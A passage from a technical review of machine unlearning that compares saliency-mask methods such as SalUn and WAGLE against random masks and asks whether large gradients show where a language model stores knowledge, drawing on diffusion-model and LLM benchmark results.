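SalUn remains competitive on the object half of the benchmark. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists SalUn's 2024 scores, which average 94.3%, beside those of newer methods. Only one newer method scored higher, averaging 95.3%. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. It forgot more objects than SalUn (94.0% against 86.9%) but preserved artistic styles slightly less well.

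### Damage outside the retain set

High retention scores can be misleading if the evaluation covers the same concepts as the retain set. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined concepts outside the retain set. In one example, they used SalUn to make the UnlearnCanvas model forget Van Gogh's style, with a retain set that covered the 20 objects. Other styles, such as ink art, visibly deteriorated.

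They also generated images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The FID worsened from 37.3 before unlearning to 49.7 after SalUn. A score for how well each image matches its caption hardly changed, falling from 0.278 to 0.276. SalUn therefore seems to have harmed the look of unrelated images more than their content.

Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, MiM-MU, which uses no retain set. Its FID on these captions was better, at 34.4, but it forgot 80% of styles and 81% of objects on UnlearnCanvas, less than SalUn did.

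A retain set helps preserve the concepts it contains. In a test on closely related bird species, Cheng and colleagues gave SalUn only the neighbouring species as retained data. SalUn kept 78% of those neighbours and MiM-MU kept 48%. In practice, though, a general image generator can draw far more than any retain set covers.

Repeated requests caused more trouble than they had in classifiers. Cheng and colleagues removed six styles one after another and checked all the earlier ones each time:

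| Measure | SalUn, first measured | SalUn, after six requests | MiM-MU, first measured | MiM-MU, after six requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First style forgotten | 84% | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| Second style forgotten | 81% | 61% | 93% | 100% |
| Other concepts kept | 85% | 60% | 91% | 67% |

The models unlearned with both methods lost much of their ability to generate other concepts, but the forgotten styles came back only with SalUn. This suggests that SalUn had partly hidden those styles rather than removed them. Fine-tuning an unlearned model tests this more directly.

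It is unclear whether the mask made any of this damage better or worse, because Cheng and colleagues did not run SalUn without it.

### Generators built on transformers

Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 use a *U-Net*, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use transformers instead (*EraseAnything++*, 2026). Results from U-Nets may not carry over to these newer models, especially since SalUn's results on image classifiers differed between convolutional networks and transformers.

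Huang and colleagues appear to have run the only published test of SalUn on a transformer-based image generator. They used DiT (diffusion transformer), which generates images from ImageNet class names, and removed five animal classes separately. They trained with SalUn for 10,000 steps per class.

| Forgotten class | Images still recognized as the class | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur-crested cockatoo | 91.2% | 18.5 |
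| Golden retriever | 46.1% | 25.3 |
| White wolf | 0% | 15.2 |
| Arctic fox | 45.9% | 408.1 |
| Otter | 87.5% | 19.7 |

SalUn completely removed the white wolf but left the other four target classes at least partly recognizable. Removing the arctic fox also destroyed the images of other classes. Huang and colleagues' own method, SFRon, removed all five target classes in 500 steps and kept FID between 13.6 and 23.3.

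The large differences between similar animals suggest that training was unstable at these settings. SalUn succeeded with the white wolf, so it can work on a transformer, and better tuning might have improved the other results. The experiment again included no comparison with a random mask or with unmasked random labelling, so it cannot show whether the choice of weights caused the failures.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of SalUn on the text-to-image transformers Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares its method with eight others on Flux, but not with SalUn. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) tests another approach on Stable Diffusion 3 and a smaller version of Flux.

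## Does a weight mask help language models forget?

Masks have improved the balance between forgetting and utility in language models, but few experiments show that choosing the right weights is the reason. The main evidence comes from WAGLE, an extension of SalUn published in 2024 by Jia and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on SalUn. WAGLE did better than a random mask on TOFU, though part of its advantage depends on a questionable measure. Only one trial on language models seems to have used a rule close to SalUn's own, and it didn't include a random mask for comparison.

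### What changes with a language model

Most language tasks have no retrained model to compare with. TOFU and MUSE are exceptions, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) includes a retrained model on both. In the WAGLE experiments, which do not include one even on TOFU, more forgetting counts as better.

The forget set is also less clearly defined. To remove the Harry Potter novels, Jia and colleagues used 200 passages of 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 100,000 tokens from a series of more than a million words. To make a model less toxic, they used 200 harmful replies. A mask computed from such a sample may miss weights that matter only for the rest of the unwanted content.

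Random labelling does not apply directly to language models either, because every token in a text is the correct "label" for the tokens before it, whereas a photograph has one label. Most language studies therefore combine a mask with gradient difference, negative preference optimization or preference optimization instead.

Finally, the mask has to cover billions of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number takes

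$$7 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB}$$

which is as much as the weights themselves take at the same precision. The finished mask needs only one bit per weight:

$$7 \times 10^9 \div 8 = 0.875 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.9 \text{ GB}$$

The mask would take 7 GB instead if each one or zero were stored as a whole byte. WAGLE uses two gradients, one for the forget set and one for the retain set, which take 28 GB if held at the same time. The developer can discard both gradients once the mask is ready.

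Computing a mask adds a modest amount of time. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, WAGLE took about four minutes to compute its mask and 30 minutes to unlearn. Unlearning without a mask also took 30 minutes. A mask over individual weights saves no time because training still computes a gradient for every weight before discarding some of them.

### How WAGLE scores a weight

SalUn's mask depends only on the forget set. Jia and colleagues wanted a score that also reflects the retain set. Their score estimates how much the forget loss would change if one weight were multiplied by 1 + μ, for a small μ, and the model then readjusted to minimize its retain loss again.

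In symbols, let ε be a list of multipliers, one per weight, which all equal 1 in the original model. The quantity to estimate is

$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)\big) - \ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})\big), \quad \text{where } \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon \odot \theta)$$

Here ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the forget and retain losses, and θ*(ε) is the readjusted model.

The change in the forget loss has two parts. Multiplying the weight θ_i by 1 + μ moves it by μθ_i, which changes the forget loss by about μθ_i times the weight's forget gradient, g_f,i. The readjustment then moves the weight again. Calculating that movement exactly requires the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights.

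Jia and colleagues replace the Hessian with a single constant, γ. This assumes that the retain loss curves equally sharply along every weight and that the weights do not interact. The readjustment then moves the weight by about −μg_r,i/γ, where g_r,i is its retain gradient, and changes the forget loss by −μg_r,i g_f,i/γ. Adding the two parts, and dropping the common factor μ and a negligible term in μ², gives the score:

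$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_{f,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of this score and updates the highest-ranked ones. The first term is an established pruning score called SNIP, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss.

Which term matters depends on the value of γ. The table compares two hypothetical weights that SalUn's rule would rank equally because they have the same forget gradient.

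| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Forget gradient | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Retain gradient | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Weight × forget gradient | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Product of gradients ÷ γ, for γ = 0.000001 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Score for γ = 0.000001 | −0.1999 | −1.99998 |
| Product of gradients ÷ γ, for γ = 10,000 | 0.00000000002 | 0.0000000002 |
| Score for γ = 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 0.00002 |

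When γ is 0.000001, the product of the gradients contributes 2,000 times as much as the other term for weight A and 100,000 times as much for weight B, and weight B ranks first. When γ is 10,000, the product contributes very little and weight A ranks first.

Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP, 10,000 for Harry Potter and 1,000,000 for toxicity. As a result, WAGLE mostly selects weights where the product of the forget and retain gradients is large on TOFU and WMDP, while on the other two tasks it mostly selects weights where the weight times its forget gradient is large. Selecting by the product of the gradients is surprising in a method meant to protect retained abilities, because it favours weights that strongly affect both losses. The ranking also ignores the sign of the score, so it treats weights whose two gradients agree the same as weights whose gradients conflict.

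They justify these values by how well the retain set represents the training data. If it is representative, as on TOFU, training has already brought the retain loss close to its minimum, so the gradients are small, and so is a rough estimate of the curvature based on them. The retain set for Harry Potter and toxicity was general web text, which represents the training data less well, so they chose a larger γ. In their tests, forgetting on TOFU improved as γ fell, while a large γ worked better for Harry Potter.

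But the derivation assumes that the original weights minimize the retain loss exactly. If they did, every retain gradient would be zero and the second term would vanish. On TOFU, WAGLE therefore ranks weights mainly by a term that is nonzero only because the model is not quite at the minimum, and a tiny γ magnifies that term. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a precise estimate of the Hessian. The small γ may still work well in practice, but it has limited theoretical support.

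### The TOFU results

Jia and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat forget 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. Their forgetting score averages four measures: their own version of forget quality, membership inference, the error rate on the forget set, and one minus the text overlap with the true answers. Their utility score averages accuracy and text overlap on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.2447 for forgetting and 0.9037 for utility.

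The table includes three other ways to limit the update. The *magnitude* mask selects the largest weights. The *Wanda* mask uses a pruning score, which is a weight's size times the strength of its input signals. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| What changes | Gradient difference: forgetting | Gradient difference: utility | Negative preference: forgetting | Negative preference: utility | Preference: forgetting | Preference: utility |
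|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.5164 | 0.8118 | 0.9581 | 0.5616 | 0.7229 | 0.8894 |
| Random mask | 0.4952 | 0.8085 | 0.9548 | 0.4229 | 0.7188 | 0.8772 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.5346 | 0.8127 | 0.9599 | 0.6189 | 0.7424 | 0.8940 |
| Magnitude mask | 0.2486 | 0.9017 | 0.2671 | 0.8957 | 0.5884 | 0.4731 |
| Wanda mask | 0.2753 | 0.8817 | 0.3294 | 0.8632 | 0.6633 | 0.7064 |
| LoRA | 0.3170 | 0.8664 | 0.9403 | 0.6798 | 0.7222 | 0.8671 |

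WAGLE beat the random mask and unmasked unlearning on both scores with all three methods. The random mask was always worse than no mask. Taken at face value, these results show that the choice of weights matters here, unlike in the class-forgetting experiments on classifiers.

With gradient difference, however, WAGLE's advantage in forgetting comes entirely from forget quality, which was 0.43 without a mask, 0.32 with a random mask and 0.53 with WAGLE. WAGLE had the lowest average on the other three measures, at 0.537, compared with 0.546 without a mask and 0.553 with a random mask. WAGLE's version of forget quality is one minus the p-value for a difference between forgotten and retained authors, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.53 means the average p-value fell from 0.57 to 0.47. Both p-values are far above the usual threshold for detecting a difference, so we can infer little from the improvement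 about how much the model forgot.

The results with negative preference optimization support WAGLE more strongly. Forgetting was about 0.96 with WAGLE, no mask and the random mask, but utility was 0.06 higher with WAGLE than with no mask and 0.20 higher than with the random mask. Accuracy on the retained authors was 59% with WAGLE, 53% without a mask and 31% with the random mask.

It is not clear why utility was 0.14 lower with the random mask than when every weight could change, since freezing some of the weights should limit the harm. This method had pushed the model close to collapse. In one example, the model answered a question about a forgotten author with a string of unreadable characters, both with and without WAGLE. Small differences between runs could have large effects on utility in such a model. The published results are averages over six runs, with no measure of how much the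 runs varied.

With this method, LoRA's utility was 0.06 higher than WAGLE's and its forgetting only 0.02 lower, although LoRA doesn't select salient weights. This suggests that limiting the update in another way can bring a similar benefit.

The random mask is also a weaker control than it was for classifiers. WAGLE worked best when it updated 80% to 95% of the weights, and a random mask of the same size is expected to contain that same share of the weights WAGLE selects. With SalUn's default of 50%, the expected overlap would be only half. WAGLE and its control therefore differ mainly in which few weights they freeze. Similar scores would be little evidence of whether the selection rule is good, and the large difference in utility is more surprising because the masks are so similar.

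A transformer alternates between *attention layers*, which combine information from different tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. With preference optimization on TOFU and an update fraction of 80%, WAGLE selected more weights in the MLP layers and in the parts of attention that carry content forward than in the parts that determine which tokens to attend to. It also selected more weights in the early and middle layers than in the later ones.

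### Why masks from pruning failed

With gradient difference and negative preference optimization, the magnitude and Wanda masks kept utility between 0.86 and 0.90, but forgetting was between 0.25 and 0.33, not far above the original model's 0.24. The models remained useful mainly because unlearning had barely changed their answers. With preference optimization, both masks allowed more forgetting, but utility fell to 0.47 with the magnitude mask and 0.71 with the Wanda mask.

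Jia and colleagues attribute the failure to pruning scores that do not depend on the forget set. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a random mask does not depend on it either and allowed nearly as much forgetting as no mask. The fraction of weights updated may be part of the reason. In a separate test with Wanda masks and negative preference optimization, forgetting dropped sharply as the researchers froze more weights. The small weights, which a magnitude mask freezes, may also be important for unlearning.

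### Hazardous knowledge, Harry Potter and toxicity

The gains were larger on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Jia and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model about the same size as Llama-2-7B. Before unlearning, its accuracy averaged 54.0% across the biology and cybersecurity subjects and was 58.2% on MMLU. Guessing would give about 25% on either test.

| Method | No mask: hazardous questions | No mask: MMLU | WAGLE: hazardous questions | WAGLE: MMLU |
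|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 34.4% | 44.6% | 31.3% | 55.3% |
| Negative preference optimization | 31.3% | 37.5% | 29.7% | 50.3% |

WAGLE raised MMLU by 11 to 13 points and also increased forgetting slightly. The measures here are simple accuracies, so the result does not depend on the unusual definition of forget quality. A weak retain loss cannot explain the low score of unmasked negative preference optimization either, because Jia and colleagues gave the retain loss four times its usual weight in that run.

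The WMDP experiments did not include a random mask, however, so the benefit could come from freezing some weights rather than from WAGLE's choice of weights. LoRA with gradient difference scored 32.2% on the hazardous questions and 43.5% on MMLU, about the same as no mask, so limiting the update does not always protect utility. This is only indirect evidence, because LoRA limits the update very differently from a random mask.

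On the Harry Potter task, with preference optimization, WAGLE reduced the overlap between the model's text and the novels from 0.165 to 0.043, while unlearning without a mask reduced it to 0.074. On one set of prompts meant to provoke toxic replies, WAGLE reduced the toxicity score from 0.103 to 0.067, while unlearning without a mask reduced it to 0.092. Average accuracy on a set of general tasks was up to one percentage point lower with WAGLE than without a mask. Neither task included a comparison with a random mask, so TOFU is the only one of the four tasks with that control.

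### Has anyone tested SalUn's own rule?

The WAGLE results do not include SalUn's rule, which ranks weights only by the size of the forget gradient. It is therefore unknown whether WAGLE's more complicated score improves on the rule it was meant to extend.

The simpler rule might do as well when γ is large. Multiplying the gradient by the weight measures how sensitive the loss is to a *proportional* change in the weight, such as 1% of its value, while the gradient alone measures sensitivity to an *absolute* change. AdamW, the optimizer used with WAGLE, tends to move large and small weights by similar absolute amounts, so the plain gradient may be a better guide to what an unlearning step will do.

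The closest trial of SalUn's rule comes from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, who used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ten books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and then removed the books one at a time. For each book, they trained the model on it further and then reversed the change:

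$$\theta_u = \theta_o - (\theta_{ft} - \theta_o)$$

Here θ_o is the model before the request, θ_ft is the model after further training and θ_u is the unlearned model. If further training moves the weights towards reproducing the book, moving them equally far in the opposite direction should make the model less able to reproduce it. A gradient mask limited which weights could change during this training. The training loss also included random labelling, which paired each passage with continuations from other parts of the book.

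Several features make this an imperfect test of SalUn:

- There is no retain loss.
- The reversal also applies to random labelling, so the model moves away from the wrong continuations, not towards them as in SalUn.
- The gradient comes from the correct and random continuations together, and the threshold is one standard deviation from the mean. If gradients followed a normal distribution, this would select about 32% of the weights.
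- Dou and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the mask presumably selected entries in the added matrices and not the model's original weights.

Without the mask, Llama-3.1 forgot more of the targeted books, but its general abilities declined faster with each unlearning request. A random mask or a lower learning rate could have had the same effect as the saliency mask, but the experiment included neither as a control.

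The models also had little to forget. Before unlearning, the word overlap between Llama's continuations and the first book, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, was 0.272, compared with 0.235 for books outside the fine-tuning set. The full method lowered the Sherlock Holmes score only to 0.252.

The differences in general ability were much larger. After ten requests, Llama scored 60% on MMLU with the full method, down from 66% originally. Reversing the training without the mask or random labelling reduced the score to zero. This comparison changes two things at once, but together with the version that omits only the mask, it suggests that the mask helped prevent collapse. Neither comparison provides evidence that selecting weights by gradient worked better than selecting them at random.

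### Selecting neurons instead of weights

Later studies have mostly changed the type of unit they select. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) selected neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-1B, a smaller open model. They also wrote that applying such methods to models that generate text token by token remained "largely unexplored".

SIMU scores a neuron by scaling its activity from zero to its normal level in a few steps. It measures how the loss on the correct answer responds at each step and adds up the responses over the forget set. Unlearning then updates only the attention layers and the neurons whose score exceeds a set share of the highest score in their layer. Agarwal and colleagues combined this mask with gradient difference and an optimizer that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

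| TOFU measure | Llama-2-7B: no mask | Llama-2-7B: SIMU | OLMo-1B: no mask | OLMo-1B: SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten answers still correct | 10.25% | 20.00% | 22.75% | 10.25% |
| Retained answers correct | 72.25% | 78.00% | 78.00% | 75.50% |
| Combined score | 0.7957 | 0.7963 | 0.8235 | 0.8438 |

The mask barely changed the combined score on Llama-2. With the mask, the model kept more of the answers it was supposed to retain, but also twice as many of those it was supposed to forget. On OLMo, the mask led to more forgetting and slightly fewer correct answers on the retained data.

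SIMU selected 0.6% of neurons in Llama-2 (722 of 131,072) but 90% in OLMo (29,554 of 32,768). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 concentrates the forgotten information in fewer neurons. The threshold was also three times as high for Llama-2, which would by itself reduce the number selected.

SIMU had a clearer benefit on LUME, a benchmark of stories, invented personal details and real documents. With Llama-2, exact-match scores on questions about the forget set were zero with or without the mask, but the score on retained questions rose from 0.62 to 0.71 with the mask. However, the study did not test a random mask for comparison. SIMU's mask let under 2% of Llama-2's MLP neurons change and did not restrict the attention layers, so most of the forgetting may have come from those layers. Freezing every MLP neuron would test this.

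### Newer models and whole layers

The WAGLE scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, since both main models date from 2023. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested a closely related rule on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 12B in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, as in the first term of WAGLE's score, and counted how many of the most sensitive weights each layer contained. They then ran gradient difference on only the top 75% of layers.

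The table shows their results for the version that ranks weights by absolute score. A higher truth ratio means more forgetting.

| TOFU measure | Llama-3.2-3B: all layers | Llama-3.2-3B: selected layers | Gemma 3 12B: all layers | Gemma 3 12B: selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio on forgotten authors | 0.497 | 0.589 | 0.289 | 0.360 |
| Utility | 0.565 | 0.562 | 0.532 | 0.589 |

Forgetting improved on both models. The gain in utility on Gemma is less certain, because the standard errors over three runs were about 0.04 with and without layer selection. Unlike masking individual weights, selecting layers also saved time, making unlearning 1.2 times as fast on Llama and 2.6 times as fast on Gemma. Datta and colleagues did not try a random 75% of layers, so the improvement in forgetting might not depend on which layers they chose.

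Other methods also use the forget gradient, but combine it with information about retained data or apply it to larger parts of the network. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2025), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, select weights by the ratio of their forget gradient to their retain gradient, then add noise to those weights before unlearning. They tested this with the same three unlearning methods as WAGLE, on TOFU, WMDP and a set of toxic prompts. *MMUnlearner* (2025) uses a ratio of squared gradients for models that handle both images and text, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses a gradient ratio to select whole layers. SURE, a baseline in *ReLearn* (2025), applies SalUn's threshold to whole modules.

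Weight masks have not become a standard baseline. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests seven training methods on models from several families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but does not test SalUn or WAGLE. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs eleven methods through the shared OpenUnlearning software. A weight mask would be much easier to judge if it were tested the same way, alongside a random mask, rather than with its own scores and settings.

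Tuning could also change the ranking of the methods. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that baseline scores in this field are unusually sensitive to each method's settings. Its example is RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the forget set. An earlier study ranked RMU below several other methods on TOFU, but RMU came second on Llama-3.1-8B after a systematic search over its settings. Jia and colleagues searched over learning rates for every method, but WAGLE also had an update fraction to tune. On TOFU, WAGLE's lead over unmasked gradient difference was 0.018 in forgetting and 0.001 in utility, small enough that better tuning of the baseline might have removed it.

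## Do large gradients show where a language model stores a fact?

A large gradient means that a small change to a weight would noticeably change the model's answer, but that weight doesn't necessarily store the fact. When researchers planted knowledge in weights they had chosen, unlearning methods changed weights almost regardless of where the knowledge was. Restricting unlearning to the weights that held the knowledge also made little difference to how much a model forgot or retained. Which weights are changed may matter more for whether forgotten knowledge comes back.

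### Storage and leverage

Either of two claims can justify a saliency mask. The *storage* claim is that training stored the knowledge in the selected weights. The *leverage* claim is that changing those weights is an efficient way to alter the output.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b. Before the model learns a fact, a is 1 and b is 2, so the output is 2. Training then changes only a, to 3, and the output rises to 6. The fact is stored in a, but the gradient of the output is 2 with respect to a (the value of b) and 3 with respect to b (the value of a). A rule that selects the weight with the larger gradient would pick b, which training did not change.

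Unlearning can bring the output back to 2 by returning a to 1 or by lowering b to 2/3. Only the first change removes what training added. The second leaves a at 3, so the output goes back to 6 if later training restores b.

Leverage follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient. Optimizers such as Adam move each selected weight about the same distance η in the first step, which changes the loss by roughly

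$$\Delta \ell \approx \eta \sum_i m_i\,|g_i|$$

where m is the mask and g_i is the gradient for weight i. Selecting the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible for a given update fraction. How much better this is than a random mask depends on the fraction. At 50%, a random mask already captures half of the total on average, so a saliency mask can have at most twice the effect. At 80% the limit is 1.25 times, but at 0.1% it is 1,000 times.

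In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found a large difference between updating the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients and updating a random 0.1%. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that could recite some paragraphs from its training data word for word. To make it forget 50 of these paragraphs without disturbing other text, they raised the loss on the paragraphs and penalized changes to how the model continued other text. After ten steps, updating the 0.1% with the largest gradients had removed more of the memorized text than updating every weight, and had disturbed other text less. Updating a random 0.1% did not achieve the aim at all.

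This is a closer test of SalUn's rule than the copyright study by Dou and colleagues, and it includes a random mask for comparison, which that study lacked. The penalty has no gradient until the model starts to change, so the gradient-based mask depended only on the memorized paragraphs. The result suggests that changing the selected weights has a large effect on recall of those paragraphs, but it doesn't show that the weights store them, because a random mask might also have worked with more steps or a higher learning rate.

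### Why one attribution method cannot check another

Testing the storage claim requires knowing where the knowledge is. An *attribution method*, such as a gradient mask, scores each part of a model by how much it contributes to an output. A researcher could compare the weights that two such methods select, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call this circular, since neither method provides an independent record of where the knowledge is. In classifiers, for example, two gradient masks overlapped heavily, yet a random mask gave equivalent results.

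The alternative is to decide where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) took sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only the weights attached to a random 1% of MLP neurons until the model had memorized the sentence. They then checked how many of those neurons each attribution method found when it selected 1% of all neurons.

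Integrated gradients, which scores neurons much as SIMU does, found 4% to 21% of the planted neurons in four models, compared with 1% expected by chance. The best method, which learned a mask by training, found 30% to 50%. Gradients therefore gave some information about storage but missed most of the planted neurons. The test covered gradients for neurons and single sentences, not a weight mask computed from a whole forget set.

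### How LACUNA plants and tracks knowledge

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues used planted models to test unlearning, which Chang and colleagues had not done with theirs. The new testbed, LACUNA, is built from two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, and uses 1,200 invented people with personal details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

They divided the people into six groups and drew a random mask for each group. The masks did not overlap, and each covered 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.

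Both models then continued training on a mixture of text. About 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text could change every weight, but text about an invented person could change only the weights in that person's group mask. The mixture included about 1.4 billion tokens of simulated web pages and posts about these people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers. Finally, the researchers trained the last two blocks to answer questions, so that they could ask the model for each detail.

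They kept only the people whose details the model had memorized and assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set. The forget set's details had therefore entered the model through a known 15% of the eligible weights. Smaller masks would have given a more precise target, but neither model memorized enough with masks of 1% or 2%.

To measure *localization precision*, they gave each weight a score, s, for how much unlearning changed it or how far it reversed the change from planting. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it:

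$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_i > s_j \mid m_i = 1,\; m_j = 0)$$

Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 means the changes are unrelated to the mask, and 1 means they separate the two sets perfectly. The researchers tried several scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

They tested three existing methods and one with privileged information:

- SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, can change every weight.
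- AlphaEdit changes one matrix in each of five preset MLP layers.
- MemFlex selects whole modules, such as a layer's weight matrices, by comparing their forget and retain gradients.
- OracleGrad uses gradient difference and changes only the weights in the forget set's true mask.

The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicted, and the MMLU column gives the change in percentage points.

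| Method | 1B: still correct | 1B: MMLU | 1B: precision | 7B: still correct | 7B: MMLU | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | −1.8 | 0.515 | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | −1.2 | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO forgot most of the addresses while barely favouring the weights that held them. This slight bias was not specific to the forget set, because also counting the weights that held information about the retained people as correct raised SimNPO's precision on the 1B model slightly, to 0.519. Precision was almost the same for the other three kinds of detail, never above 0.516 for any method except the oracle.

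### What LACUNA leaves open about gradient masks

MemFlex is the only method in these tests that uses gradients to choose what to change, and it chooses whole modules. The planted details are scattered at random over individual weights, so the forget set's mask covers about 15% of the weights in any large eligible module, and no choice of modules could have scored much above 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the modules that MemFlex could edit and found no improvement, but that tests how MemFlex changes weights after it has selected the modules.

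The comparison did not include SalUn's mask or WAGLE's, and SimNPO provides only weak evidence about them. Gradients drove SimNPO's updates, but with an optimizer like Adam, the final changes show little about which weights had large gradients at the start. A direct test would take little compute and no unlearning. It would compute one forget-set gradient on a LACUNA model, rank the weights by the gradient's absolute value and compare the ranking with the true mask.

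The oracle's success is also hard to interpret. After unlearning, the researchers trained each model to answer questions about other invented people, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad differed from the other methods in both its loss and its choice of weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference with a random mask or with no mask, so either the loss or the choice of weights could explain OracleGrad's results.

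### Does changing the right weights help?

Similar doubts arose earlier about *model editing*, which replaces one fact in a model with another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used *causal tracing* to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", restores the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

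Hase and colleagues then used the editing method ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But it also means that an edit could override a fact at almost any layer. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

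They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the correct answer, which is closer to unlearning. In all their variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. These experiments examined where information passes through the model, not which weights have large gradients.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) extended the question to unlearning and included the controls missing from LACUNA. They made Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 7B forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. They selected weights in units called *value vectors*. Each value vector is the set of weights that determines what one MLP neuron adds to the model's internal state when the neuron is active.

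They first selected 10% of the value vectors with each of three published methods, ran negative preference optimization on those vectors, and compared the results with those from a random 10%. Any method can forget more if it retains less, so they blended the unlearned model with the original in small steps and plotted forgetting against retention. The table gives the area under that curve, where higher is better. "Activations" selects the neurons that contribute most strongly when the model produces the answer.

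| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

The random selection did best on both models. It also had the best forget quality at the point where utility fell to 95% of its original value. This version of WAGLE scored whole vectors, so Lee and colleagues also tested the original version on Llama, updating 80% of individual weights. It again did slightly worse than the random mask, scoring 0.532 against 0.536. The WAGLE study had found the opposite on TOFU, but it used an older model and different measures.

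These methods might have failed because they selected the wrong vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retained authors. The result serves as the retrained model.
2. They trained a random 10% of its value vectors on the forgotten authors and froze everything else.
3. They ran unlearning on those planted vectors, and separately on another random 10% that did not overlap with them.

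Knowing which vectors were planted made almost no difference. With negative preference optimization on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the averages differed by at most 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3. This was not an equivalence test, but the differences are small compared with those between the selection methods in the first experiment.

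In a further test, they trained the Llama model to match the retrained model's MLP outputs at every layer. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones. Evidently, more than one set of weights can reproduce the retrained model's internal activity, not just its answers.

### Targeting the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They experimented on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research suggested that early MLP layers in such models look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal state, and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

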